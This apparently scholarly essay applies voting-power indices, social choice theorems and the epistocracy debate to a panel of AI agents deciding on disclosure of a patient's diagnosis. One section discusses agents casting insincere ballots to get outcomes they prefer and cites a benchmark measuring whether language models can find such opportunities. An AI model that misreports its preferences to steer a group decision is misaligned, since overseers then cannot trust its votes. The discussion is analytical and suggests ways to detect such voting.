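With log-odds weights, each of the hospital's 0.9 agents holds 39% of the total weight (2.197 of 5.610), and each 0.6 agent holds 7%. A stronger agent therefore has more than five times the weight of a weaker one. To check whether it also has more than five times the influence, we can list every group of agents with more than half of the weight and see whose departure would make the group lose.

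| Agents supporting an option | Number of such groups | Who is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Both stronger agents and at most one weaker one | 4 | Each stronger agent |
| Both stronger agents and two or three weaker ones | 4 | Nobody |
| One stronger agent and two weaker ones | 6 | All three |
| One stronger agent and all three weaker ones | 2 | The stronger agent |

Each stronger agent is decisive in eight of these 16 groups, and each weaker one in four. That makes 28 decisive votes in total, so a stronger agent has 8/28 of the voting power, or 29%, and a weaker one has 4/28, or 14%. A stronger agent therefore has twice the power of a weaker one, although its vote has 5.4 times the weight.

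These shares are the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. The absolute Banzhaf measure is the chance that an agent's vote decides the outcome when all the others vote by tossing a coin:

(number of groups of other agents that lose without the agent and win with it) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where *n* is the number of agents. The hospital's other four agents can vote in 16 ways, so the measure is 8/16 = 0.5 for a stronger agent and 4/16 = 0.25 for a weaker one. With equal votes it would be 6/16 = 0.375 for everyone.

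Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a different index in 1954. Agents join a proposal's supporters one at a time, and the pivotal agent is the one whose votes bring the total up to what the proposal needs to pass. An agent's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. The hospital's agents can join in 120 orders. Each stronger agent is pivotal in 36 of them (30%) and each weaker one in 16 (13%).

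Large changes in the weights can leave every agent's power the same. If each stronger agent had a weight of 100 and each weaker one a weight of 1, a stronger agent would hold 49% of the total weight and a weaker one 0.5%. The same groups of agents would still have enough weight to win, so the power figures would not change.

Changing the quota can matter much more. If a hospital considers a wrongful disclosure five times as bad as wrongful silence, the quota is 3.610, and each weaker agent's power falls from 14% to zero. Each stronger agent's share of power rises from 29% to 50%, even though it is still decisive in the same number of cases, eight of 16.

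### Influence and shares of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, warn against treating shares of voting power as amounts of power. Five equal agents each have a 20% share under both majority rule and unanimity. But of the 16 ways the other four can vote yes or no, an agent's vote decides the outcome in six under majority rule and in only one under unanimity.

They also argue that the two indices measure different things. Banzhaf's measures a member's influence over the outcome. Shapley and Shubik's, which came from bargaining theory, estimates how much of a fixed prize a member can expect when the winners divide it. A disclosure decision has no prize to divide, because everyone gets the same result, so Banzhaf's index fits the hospital better.

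The choice of index matters little for the hospital's five agents, but it can matter a lot when one large voter faces many small ones. Suppose one agent has 400 votes, 600 others have one vote each, and a proposal needs 501. The large agent's Shapley–Shubik index is 67%. Its Banzhaf index is close to 100%, because if the others vote by coin toss, they nearly always split close to 300–300 and the large agent decides almost every vote. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), which studies the International Monetary Fund, uses only the Banzhaf index, citing evidence that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's real influence in such bodies.

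### Votes that could never count

In 1958 the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had a quarter of Germany's votes with less than a hundredth of its population, but its vote could never change the result, except where the treaty set additional conditions, such as unanimity. To be decisive, it needed the other supporters to have exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other member had an even number. The Banzhaf index is 24% for each of the three largest members, 14% each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg.

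Researchers still use both indices to study the Council. The present rules require a minimum number of states to block a proposal, but *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) finds that this requirement has almost no effect on any state's measured power.

Banzhaf raised the problem in the United States in 1965. The Supreme Court had recently required electoral districts to make each person's vote as nearly equal as possible. Some local governments hoped to keep their unequal districts and give each representative votes in proportion to their district's population. Banzhaf replied that this doesn't work, because a legislator's power depends on how many combinations of votes they can turn from defeat to victory.

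One of his examples was the board of Nassau County, New York. In his account, its six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure, while one of them had at most 14 votes even with the support of all three small members. The three largest therefore had a third of the power each. The other three, who represented about 16% of the population, had none. (Some American courts adopted Banzhaf's measure, though the Supreme Court later rejected it.)

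With a quota of 3.610, the hospital's three weaker agents, like Luxembourg, have votes that cannot affect the result. The hospital could still truthfully tell a patient that five agents had voted.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, had worked out essentially the same measure in 1946, but other researchers forgot it. The United Nations was new, and Penrose wanted to know how much power each country's delegate should have in a world assembly for every person to have equal influence.

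A person's vote changes the assembly's decision if it changes how their delegate votes and the delegate's vote changes the outcome. If everyone in a group of *n* people votes by tossing a coin, the chance that one person decides the delegate's vote is about √(2/(π*n*)). This is 8% in a group of 100 and 4% in a group of 400, so the larger group's delegate needs twice the power to give each member the same influence. Under Penrose's rule, a delegate's power should therefore be proportional to the square root of the number of people it represents.

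The square-root rule sets targets for voting power that small panels can't always meet. Suppose three agents represent 400 patients, 100 nurses and 100 relatives. Weights of 4, 1 and 1 let the patients' agent decide every vote. Square-root weights of 2, 1 and 1 make it decisive in three of the four ways the other two agents can vote, while each of the others is decisive in only one of four. The patients' agent then has three times the power of each other agent, instead of the intended twice. No choice of weights and quota gives exactly twice. In large assemblies without a dominant member, power usually follows weight more closely.

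Penrose assumed that people choose independently between two options, that they are equally likely to choose either, and that delegates vote with their group's majority. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, replaced the two options with a continuous range, such as possible tax rates. They still arrived at the square-root rule when everyone's opinions were independent. But when opinions differed enough between groups, delegates needed Shapley–Shubik shares roughly proportional to population.

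That seems closer to the hospital's situation, since patients are likely to share views about privacy that relatives don't. By this standard, weights of 2, 1 and 1 are exactly right, because they give the patients' agent a Shapley–Shubik index of 2/3 and the other two agents 1/6 each, which matches the 4 to 1 ratio between the groups.

### When votes are not coin tosses

The main criticism of these measures is that they treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption on American and European elections. If people voted by coin flip, the winner's percentage margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, an exponent of −0.5. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent for the states' results was −0.16. Elections in large states were hardly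 closer than in small ones, because events such as recessions and scandals move many voters in the same direction.

To check this explanation, the researchers removed the national swings from the data and randomly reassigned congressional districts to imaginary states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts. They concluded that votes in proportion to population are basically fair, and that the square-root rule gives people in large states too little influence.

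The hospital's agents don't vote by coin toss either, since the two stronger ones agree in 82% of cases. A weaker agent is decisive only when the two stronger agents disagree (18% of cases) and the other two weaker agents split (48%). This happens in 8.6% of cases, compared with 25% if every agent tossed a coin. A stronger agent is decisive when the other stronger agent disagrees with the majority of the three weaker ones, which happens in 38% of cases, compared with 50% under coin tosses. A stronger agent therefore has 4.4 times the power of a weaker one, which is much closer to the ratio of their weights than the factor of two that coin tosses would give.

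These figures apply to agents that err independently. If the three weaker agents were copies of one model, none of them would be decisive alone, because the other two would always agree. Together they would still decide every case on which the stronger agents disagreed. Measuring each agent's power separately would miss the considerable power of a vendor that supplied all three, so the hospital should also calculate the power of everyone who controls a bloc.

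Felsenthal and Machover recall that Banzhaf distinguished the power inherent in a rule from the power that members have in practice. Penrose defended treating votes as coin tosses by arguing that a representative's future decisions are hard to predict. This defence is reasonable when the rules are written before any votes have taken place. But once the hospital has a voting record, it can count how often each agent was decisive.

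Even a perfect measure of power doesn't show whether an agent uses its power well. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) adapts both indices to groups of AI classifiers with equal votes. The adapted indices add credit when a classifier's vote moves a group towards the right answer and subtract it when the vote moves a group away. If three of five classifiers are right, each of the three has a Banzhaf value of 11/32, and each of the other two has −9/32. The method needs known correct answers, so the hospital could use it to audit diagnoses but not disclosure decisions.

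### May's theorem and anonymity

Social choice theory can also say precisely what a group gives up when it moves from equal to unequal votes. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Decisiveness.** The rule gives a result for every possible set of votes, though the result may be a tie.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result.
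- **Neutrality.** If every voter switches to the opposite option, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

Weighted majority rule picks the winner by the sign of a weighted sum, in which a vote for A is +1, a vote for B is −1 and an abstention is 0. The sum is defined for every set of votes and changes sign when all the votes do. If all weights are positive, it also rises whenever an agent moves towards A. The rule therefore meets all of May's conditions except anonymity.

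In the hospital vote, the two stronger agents vote for silence and outweigh the three weaker agents, who vote for telling the family. If one of the stronger agents swaps ballots with a weaker one, the count is still three to two for telling the family, but telling now wins the weighted vote by 3.008 to 2.602.

Other designs violate more conditions. An agent with a weight of zero can't break a tie, and an agent with a negative weight hurts the option it supports, so both violate positive responsiveness. Setting a threshold of 3.610 for telling the family violates neutrality, because silence needs less support. That may be justified, but only by the harm of disclosure, not by the agents' competence.

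Among people, anonymity prevents a voter's identity from affecting how much their vote counts. It also prevents anyone from choosing weights to get the result they want. The first protection seems less important for machines. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) observe in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* that people may find taking part fulfilling whatever the result, while language-model agents gain nothing from it. Equal votes also allow operators to gain influence over a group by running many copies of an agent.

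The second protection matters as much as ever, because someone still sets the agents' voting weights. If the agents represent people, unequal weights may also give those people an unequal say.

### Arrow's theorem and cycles

A more general problem arises when there are at least three options. Arrow proved in 1951 that, in this case, only a dictatorship meets four conditions for a rule that turns voters' rankings into a group ranking. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. And the group's ranking must be transitive, so that if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. In a dictatorship, the group always adopts one particular voter's strict preferences. The theorem also applies to votes among moral theories.

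The theorem doesn't assume equal votes, so unequal weights are no escape from it. Suppose three agents have weights of 4, 3 and 2.

| Agent | Weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | Stay silent | Ask the patient again | Tell the family |
| Y | 3 | Ask the patient again | Tell the family | Stay silent |
| Z | 2 | Tell the family | Stay silent | Ask the patient again |

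Staying silent beats asking again by 6 to 3, asking again beats telling the family by 7 to 2, and telling the family beats staying silent by 5 to 4. Whatever the hospital does, a weighted majority prefers something else. Any two of these agents outvote the third, so the same options would win if each agent had one vote.

Whoever decides the order of the votes can then decide the outcome. If the hospital first compares silence with asking again, silence wins but then loses to telling the family. If it first compares asking again with telling the family, asking again wins but then loses to silence. A program that lists the options alphabetically might determine the outcome without anyone noticing.

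Raising X's weight to 6 ends the cycle, because X then outvotes the other two together. The group's ranking becomes X's ranking, which makes X a dictator in Arrow's sense. None of the hospital's five agents is a dictator, but their votes can still cycle. The same cycle would appear if one of the two stronger agents had X's ranking, the other had Y's, and all three weaker agents had Z's.

In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove the stronger result that if a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, some set of rankings produces a cycle that runs through every option.

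Cycles also occur in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters that rank language models. It found at least one majority cycle in 51 of 57 exam subjects. But it searched many combinations of measures and models, so this result shows that cycles are easy to find, not that a typical vote produces one.

Giving one agent more than half the weight makes it a dictator, but the group's choices may still be cyclical if that agent's own choices are. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a single model's choices between pairs of options can be cyclical, and that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicts them better than one ranking does.

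Cycles can't occur when the options lie on a line and each agent likes an option less the further it is from its favourite. For example, the hospital's options might run from silence, through revealing only how serious the illness is, to telling the family everything. The weighted median then beats every other option. It is the option at which the weights, added up from one end of the line, first pass half the total. If agents with weights of 4, 3 and 2 favour the three options in that order, the sum passes 4.5 at the second, so the hospital reveals only how serious the illness is. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the method no longer has to work for every set of rankings. It can fail if an agent thinks partial disclosure is worse than either extreme.

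### Strategic votes

So far, the agents have reported their preferences honestly, but they may do better by misreporting them. Suppose X's first choice is now to tell the family, Y's is to stay silent and Z's is to ask again. If the option with the most weight wins, telling the family wins with 4, against 3 for silence and 2 for asking again. But if Z prefers silence to telling, it gets a better result by voting for silence, which then wins by 5 to 4.

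The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this problem is general. If a rule picks one winner without using chance, allows at least three options to win, and isn't a dictatorship, then in some situation a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Weights don't change this, and an agent that knows everyone's weights can more easily work out when a false vote would help. Exaggeration causes a similar problem when a system averages people's moral preferences. With only two options and positive weights, though, an agent can't gain by voting against its own preference, which is a good reason to put two-option questions to a panel where possible.

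*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether language models can find such opportunities. The test has 600 elections with five voters each, and in half of them a false ballot would get the model a result it prefers. The model sees all the other ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could cast. The paper reports baselines but no model results. In the elections where a false ballot can help, a random ballot succeeds 22% of the time. The rate ranges from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes. A model would have to do clearly better than random to count as a skilled strategist.

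A hospital can instruct its agents to vote sincerely, but it sees only their ballots, so it can't be sure that they do. It could look for agents whose votes change when they learn the others' weights, or it could keep the weights secret from the agents, though it shouldn't keep them secret from the patient.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Rankings leave out how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what follows if a group takes this into account. Suppose each person has consistent preferences over gambles, such as a 50% chance that the family finds out, and these preferences meet the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. Suppose the group's preferences meet the same conditions, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum:

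*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, plus a constant.

Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility and *a*ᵢ is their weight. If the group must also prefer any option that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, the weights can all be positive.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it is a weaker argument for weighted decisions than it looks. Suppose telling the family lowers the patient's utility by 10 and raises the husband's by 4. With equal weights, the sum is −10 + 4 = −6, and the hospital stays silent. If the husband's weight is three times the patient's, the sum is −10 + 12 = 2, and the hospital tells the family. Both choices satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

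Insisting on equal weights would not be enough either. A person's preferences over gambles stay the same if we multiply all of that person's utilities by ten, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until we have a common scale for different people's gains and losses. Someone has to supply that scale and then justify counting everyone equally or unequally, and neither the scale nor the justification can be derived from the theorem or from the agents' competence.

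### Changing the rule among language models

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that most of the 52 systems they examined relied on a single decider or a simple vote. They then built GEDI, a program that applies different voting rules to the same ballots, and tested it on exam questions with groups of ten language-model agents. All the agents in a group used the same model.

GPT-4, now long out of date, had an accuracy of 75.6% on one exam when the program followed one agent at random. Accuracy was 82.5% when the most popular first choice won, and 81.9% under each of five other rules that used the full rankings. For Llama-3-70B, no ranking rule raised accuracy on the same exam by more than 0.6 points. The choice of voting rule therefore mattered less than whether the agents voted at all, and for some models voting made little difference.

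The researchers also tested an extra agent that saw all the ballots and decided alone. With GPT-4, its accuracy was 82.1%, about the same as voting. With the smaller Llama-3-8B, its accuracy fell to 36.5%, compared with 45.0% for a random agent. When the researchers replaced working agents with ones that voted at random, the single decider was the first to fail, while most voting rules held up until about four of the ten agents were unreliable. This is a practical argument against giving one agent more than half the weight, even if it seems to be the best.

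*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three levels of required agreement and kept everything else the same. In groups of three agents running on Llama 3 8B, voting scored 13.2 points higher on average in reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher in knowledge tests. Voting's advantage in reasoning ranged from 0.2 points on one test to 26.4 points on murder mysteries. Approval voting, in which agents can support as many options as they like, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved everything. A rule that works well for people may therefore fail with agents that agree too readily.

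The best rule may also depend on the model. In a test of legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally worked better for models with at least 30 billion parameters, while voting worked better for models with about 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt the dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong.

These experiments mostly changed the rule and left the votes equal. Tillmann describes one that changed the weights. It compared equal votes, votes weighted by the agents' stated confidence, and votes weighted by that confidence after a correction for overconfidence. The corrected weights did slightly better than the other two methods.

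All these tests score a group by how often it finds a known answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest building a test that measures how well a decision represents the voters' preferences. That test would be more useful for a panel that speaks for patients and families, and a voting rule that scores highest on exam questions might not score highest on it.

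## Equality: the democratic objection to unequal votes

Weighted voting violates only one of the four conditions in May's theorem, anonymity. How much that matters depends on why votes should be equal. Philosophers have mostly debated this question about citizens, since some citizens know far more about politics than others. They use the term "epistocracy" for government by those who know more.

### Mill's extra votes for the educated

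In 1861 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that everyone should have at least one vote and that educated people should have several. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), and Cerovac (2016), in *Plural Voting and J. S. Mill's Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, reconstruct the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A vote gives power over other people as well as over oneself, and people have no equal claim to power over others.
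2. A good government improves its citizens and makes the best use of the abilities they already have.
3. Everyone should have a vote, because taking part improves people and varied perspectives improve decisions.
4. Some people judge political questions better than others, and a good education improves that judgment.
5. Educated people should therefore have more votes.

The third premise deals with an old objection to rule by the wise. Aristotle argued that the wisest person usually decides better with the next wisest than alone. Mill could agree, because under plural voting everyone takes part. But as Estlund points out, hearing varied perspectives doesn't require giving everyone an equal vote, or even any vote, since the wise could listen to everyone and then vote among themselves. The hospital could likewise let its three weaker agents give their reasons without counting their votes.

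Mill also feared that manual workers, who were the majority, would pass laws in their own interest without having to persuade anyone. He thought extra votes for the educated would force both sides to argue their case. Mill didn't want the educated to dominate either, and thought people did best when "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". By that standard, log-odds weights give the hospital's two stronger agents too much power, because those two win whenever they agree, whatever reasons the others give.

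According to Cerovac, Mill wanted small expert commissions to draft the laws, and extra votes to improve the aims that parliament set for those commissions. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Philip Kitcher instead want citizens to choose the aims as equals, and experts to have more say only over the means. Their division suits the hospital better than Mill's. The hospital could weight the agents' answers about whether a disease is hereditary, and leave people an equal say in how much privacy matters.

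### Brennan's case for a competent electorate

Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, goes further than Mill and would take the vote away from citizens who can't show that they are competent. The argument has five steps:

1. It is unjust to impose a high-stakes decision on people by force if those who make it are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or if they make it in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Brennan calls this the competence principle.
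2. Governments impose their decisions by force, and these decisions can cost people their property, their freedom or their lives.
3. In a democracy the voters choose who governs, and many voters are ignorant or irrational about politics.
4. Universal suffrage is therefore unjust.
5. Excluding incompetent voters, perhaps with an exam, may be unjust too, but it is less unjust and would probably lead to better policies.

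Brennan supports the first premise with the example of a jury that ignores the trial or convicts a defendant for being Muslim. Nobody should enforce such a verdict, even if the same jury decided all its other cases well, because defendants have a right to a competent decision in their own case.

Applied to machines, Brennan's principle is stricter than the usual argument from accuracy. Suppose the hospital's agents overlook a nurse's note that explains why the patient wants privacy. Under the principle, the hospital shouldn't act on their vote, even though the panel is right 92.7% of the time. The principle also doesn't justify giving the best agents extra votes, because it sets a minimum standard, and agents that meet it could all have one vote each.

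### Why knowing more doesn't make someone boss

Estlund's book *Democratic Authority*, as Brennan summarises it, identifies three claims behind most arguments for epistocracy: that some political questions have correct answers, that some citizens know more of these answers than others, and that their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third. For example, a nutritionist who knows which diet would be best for you still has no right to force you to follow it.

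That isn't enough to defeat epistocracy, because somebody has to make political decisions, and their knowledge might be one good reason to choose them. Estlund therefore adds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Some objections don't count, such as a complaint that an arrangement gives too much power to the fairies. But a point of view can be mistaken and still be qualified, and Estlund doesn't say exactly which ones are.

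Education seems to pass this test. Estlund grants that no reasonable person could deny that, other things being equal, a well-educated population rules itself better. It doesn't follow that its educated members should have more votes, because they may share some other feature that harms their judgment. If racists were more likely than others to seek an education, for example, their racism might cancel out the benefit of their education. Estlund calls this the demographic objection.

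A defender of extra votes could propose giving them only to a sample of educated people that matches the population by race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the sample might still have biases that nobody can test for or has thought of. Rulers have so often claimed to be wiser than the people they ruled that this suspicion is reasonable even if it turns out to be false. In Estlund's view, a claim of superior wisdom cannot justify unequal power if people can reasonably object to it in this way.

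The same reasoning undermines some defences of equality. If someone argued that rural people need an equal vote because they have special insight, others could reasonably suspect that rural people have special blind spots. Estlund doesn't claim to have shown that votes should be equal, and is unsure whether every formal inequality should be rejected, such as the greater power of legislators and judges.

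### Replies to Estlund

Brennan answers that the case for epistocracy requires only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. This reply avoids Estlund's slogan, but perhaps not the underlying problem. Taking away some people's votes increases everyone else's share of power, and the remaining voters must still explain why they may rule the people they have excluded.

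Brennan's second answer compares exams with voting ages. Some seventeen-year-olds would vote better than many adults, so a reasonable person could object to any age limit. We put up with this because the injustice is small. Brennan thinks an exam would be about as unjust as an age limit, and much less unjust than enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent. However, everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, whereas some people might never pass an exam. Brennan expects that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort, but admits that a party in power could use the exam to exclude its opponents.

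Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, challenges this defence of democracy by asking why, if experts would make much more just decisions, we should give those decisions up to satisfy every qualified point of view, including the mistaken ones. Estlund suspects that an appeal to equality won't be enough unless democracy also makes fairly good decisions. That seems right, because a hospital that gave equal votes to agents no more accurate than coin tosses could offer little justification to a patient it had failed.

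Estlund also compares epistocracy with paternalism. Adults may overrule young children because children fall below some level of competence and adults do much better. But nobody may overrule a competent adult's private choices merely because they would choose better. A panel with an excellent record may therefore have some claim to decide for a confused patient, but much less claim to decide for one who understands the situation.

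### Equal standing and hierarchy

Christiano objects to unequal votes even if they lead to better decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his argument starts from three ideas: everyone's interests matter equally, everyone is biased and fallible about what those interests are, and people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals. When people disagree about how to run the society they share, only an equal say shows publicly that they are equals. An unequal vote can lower people's public standing whether or not they feel offended, so Christiano's objection doesn't depend on rejecting Mill's view that only a fool would feel offended because someone else's opinion counted for more. A weakness of Christiano's view is that a minority with equal votes may lose every time, which doesn't look much like equal treatment either.

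Niko Kolodny objects that unequal political power creates a social hierarchy. Political decisions involve force, and the power to use force usually determines who gets other kinds of power. People with more control over that force therefore have a higher social status than everyone else, even if they rule well. Estlund replies that if a slight hierarchy led to far more just decisions, it isn't obvious that avoiding the hierarchy would matter more.

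Estlund describes democracy as "symmetrical subjection". Citizens are all subject to one another's power, but no one has legal power over another person that the other lacks in return. This symmetry fails if some people have more power over the laws, for instance because their votes count double. It also fails, even if everyone has one vote, if some of those who make the laws do not have to obey them, like officials from a colonising state who vote on a colony's laws.

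### The objections applied to machines

Giving an agent a low weight probably doesn't insult it. If it has no claim to equal respect, neither Christiano nor Kolodny gives it grounds for complaint. The patient still has such a claim, but giving the five agents equal votes would not satisfy it. None of the agents will ever have its own diagnosis revealed to its family, so in Estlund's terms they are in the position of the colonial officials, whatever their weights.

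*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) argues that if an AI system's rules coerce people, the main coercer is the person or organisation that chose those rules. On this view, the patient is subject to the managers and vendors who chose the agents and set their weights. This inequality exists even when all the agents' votes are equal, but unequal weights give the managers another way to influence the result that patients are unlikely to notice.

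Not every vote raises this problem. Estlund notes that a vote on the name of a building isn't clearly a use of power over anyone. The hospital could let agents with unequal votes choose names for its wards, and patients would have little reason to object.

The demographic objection carries over almost unchanged, but it now concerns developers, training data and whoever wrote the test. Suppose the two stronger agents were trained on records with few patients from a minority that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients. The two agents are right 50% of the time for these patients and 94.4% of the time for everyone else, so they still score 0.9 overall. The weaker agents are right 60% of the time for both groups.

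With log-odds weights, the panel is right in 96% of the other patients' cases but only 57.4% of the minority's. With equal votes, it would be right in 61.2% of the minority's cases, and a majority vote among the three weaker agents alone would be right in 64.8%. The weights raise accuracy overall but lower it for the patients the panel already serves worst.

A hospital can examine its agents more thoroughly than a government can examine its voters. It can change the patient's religion in thousands of test cases and see whether the agents' votes change. This answers part of Estlund's objection, because the hospital can test for some hidden biases, but only those that somebody has thought of. Choosing agents from several developers is like correcting the sample of educated voters. It may leave errors that all the agents share, as it did with Kohli's models.

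If agents speak for particular people, the equality objection applies in full. Suppose the patient's agent has a competence of 0.6 and the husband's agent has 0.9. Log-odds weights would give the husband 5.4 times the patient's weight because his software was better. If better agents cost more, the rich could buy extra votes. The weights should instead depend on the people represented, whether they count equally or in proportion to their stakes.

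If AI agents had moral standing of their own, giving their votes little weight might wrong them, but they wouldn't necessarily deserve equal votes. Children have full moral standing, yet most people accept that they can't vote. An agent would also have no obvious claim to a say in a decision that doesn't affect it, just as a stranger has no obvious claim to decide whether a family learns a relative's diagnosis. The agent's claim would be stronger in a decision about itself, such as whether to shut it down.

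### Experts or the public

Developers face a similar choice when they decide which rules an AI system should follow. Steingrüber and Baum call an approach epistocratic if the rules come from moral theories or experts, and democratic if the people affected determine them. Both approaches can use the same training techniques. For example, either experts or the public could write the list of principles that a model learns from.

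The case for the democratic approach starts from uncertainty. If we knew that a rule was right, we could justify imposing it by showing why. But reasonable people disagree about morality, and about whether moral questions have right answers at all. Steingrüber and Baum say that this leaves a "justificatory gap", which democrats hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say. To show that experts would otherwise coerce people illegitimately, democrats have to establish four things:

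- An AI system's rules can coerce the people who use it.
- That coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process would justify it.
- Experts have no other way to prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce you if you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself, though it might if everyone had to shop through it. The claim that coercion is wrong is itself a moral claim, so people who appeal to moral uncertainty must explain why they are more certain of it than of other moral claims. People who disagree deeply may agree only on rules too minimal to restrain an AI system.

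Experts therefore have two possible defences for setting the rules. They could make sure people can always choose between differently aligned systems, so that no system coerces them. Or they could use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted value, though this defence is only as strong as the case for that rule.

The first defence would rarely help the hospital. A patient already in bed can't easily move to a hospital with different agents, and moving is useless once the family knows. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone. For some uses, they suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against AI monopolies.

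### When deference becomes unconditional

The better an expert system gets, the harder it is for anyone to have a good reason to overrule it. In the hospital vote, the odds that silence is right are 24 to 1. If a doctor disagrees and the hospital counts the doctor's view as one more independent vote, the doctor needs a competence above 0.96 to change the decision. If the two stronger agents improved from 0.9 to 0.99, that threshold would rise to 0.9996. The doctor would keep the right to overrule the panel but would almost never have good reason to use it, so conditional deference would in practice become unconditional.

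The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about the jury theorem. If a large majority is almost certainly right, the minority should apparently give up their opinions as well as obey the decision. Yet scientists don't usually conclude they are wrong just because most of their colleagues disagree, though the disagreement may make them hesitate.

This argument for deference assumes the doctor and the agents are judging the same evidence. If the doctor has found a note the agents never saw, their past record is a poor guide to whether they are right this time. Shared errors can also make the odds much less lopsided than the formula implies. The hospital should therefore let staff overrule the panel when they can state a reason the panel missed, and delay the decision while they check.

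Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, favour more caution with systems that summarise what a group of people wants. They think people should treat the results as compasses that suggest a direction, never as binding decisions. They fear, among other things, that people will rely too much on these systems and mistake their outputs for the group's own judgment.

### Who sets the weights

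Someone must choose the agents' weights before a weighted vote. If people disagree about the weights, they could vote on them, but they would first need to agree on the weights for that vote, and so on without end.

The agents can't settle the matter by voting on it themselves, because the result could depend on which rule the vote used. If every agent wanted as much influence as possible, the two stronger agents would win a vote held with log-odds weights and keep those weights, while the three weaker agents would win a vote held with equal votes and keep equal votes.

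Equal votes among people need a justification too. Steingrüber and Baum point out that any democratic process rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. Voting on those assumptions would raise the same problem, so at some point they have to be defended by argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Singer's argument that people who each insist on their own way of arranging things are in effect all claiming to be dictator, and that an equal say is a fair compromise because everyone gives up the same amount. That is a good reason to start with equal votes among people, who might then adopt unequal weights for the agents.

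A stricter alternative is to require everyone affected to accept the weights, so that nobody could complain that others had imposed them. But the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock noted that the time and effort of bargaining rise steeply as a group approaches unanimity. If each person independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, a group of 20 will accept it unanimously 36% of the time, and a group of 100 less than 1% of the time. When a group fails to agree, the existing arrangement usually stays in place, which suits those who benefit from it. New patients, who have not accepted the weights, also arrive every day. Unanimity works best for a decision that mainly concerns one patient, because that patient's consent may be all the hospital needs.

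An equal vote on whether to adopt unequal weights is much easier to arrange. John Locke thought a majority could even choose a monarchy. On Christiano's view, by contrast, a society can't vote to abolish some of its members' democratic rights, because that would destroy the public equality that justified the vote. Under his view, patients and staff could adopt unequal weights for agents that give advice, but not a system that permanently gave some patients less say than others.

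Revocable delegation lets people give power to AI agents and take it back. This resembles an elected parliament, whose members have more power than other citizens but depend on them to stay in office. Blockchain-based organisations show how delegation can go wrong. They often give members votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this is widely seen as rule by the wealthy, and that delegation may give a few participants enormous voting power. *Toward Web 4.0* cites research that found that participation averaged only 6.3% and that the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of the voting power. It adds that no such organisation currently limits the share of votes that AI agents may hold.

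Members who seldom vote are unlikely to notice when they should take their power back. Delegated power should therefore expire unless members renew it. The hospital would also have to tell the patient before the agents' decision takes effect, because withdrawing support afterwards can't make the diagnosis private again.

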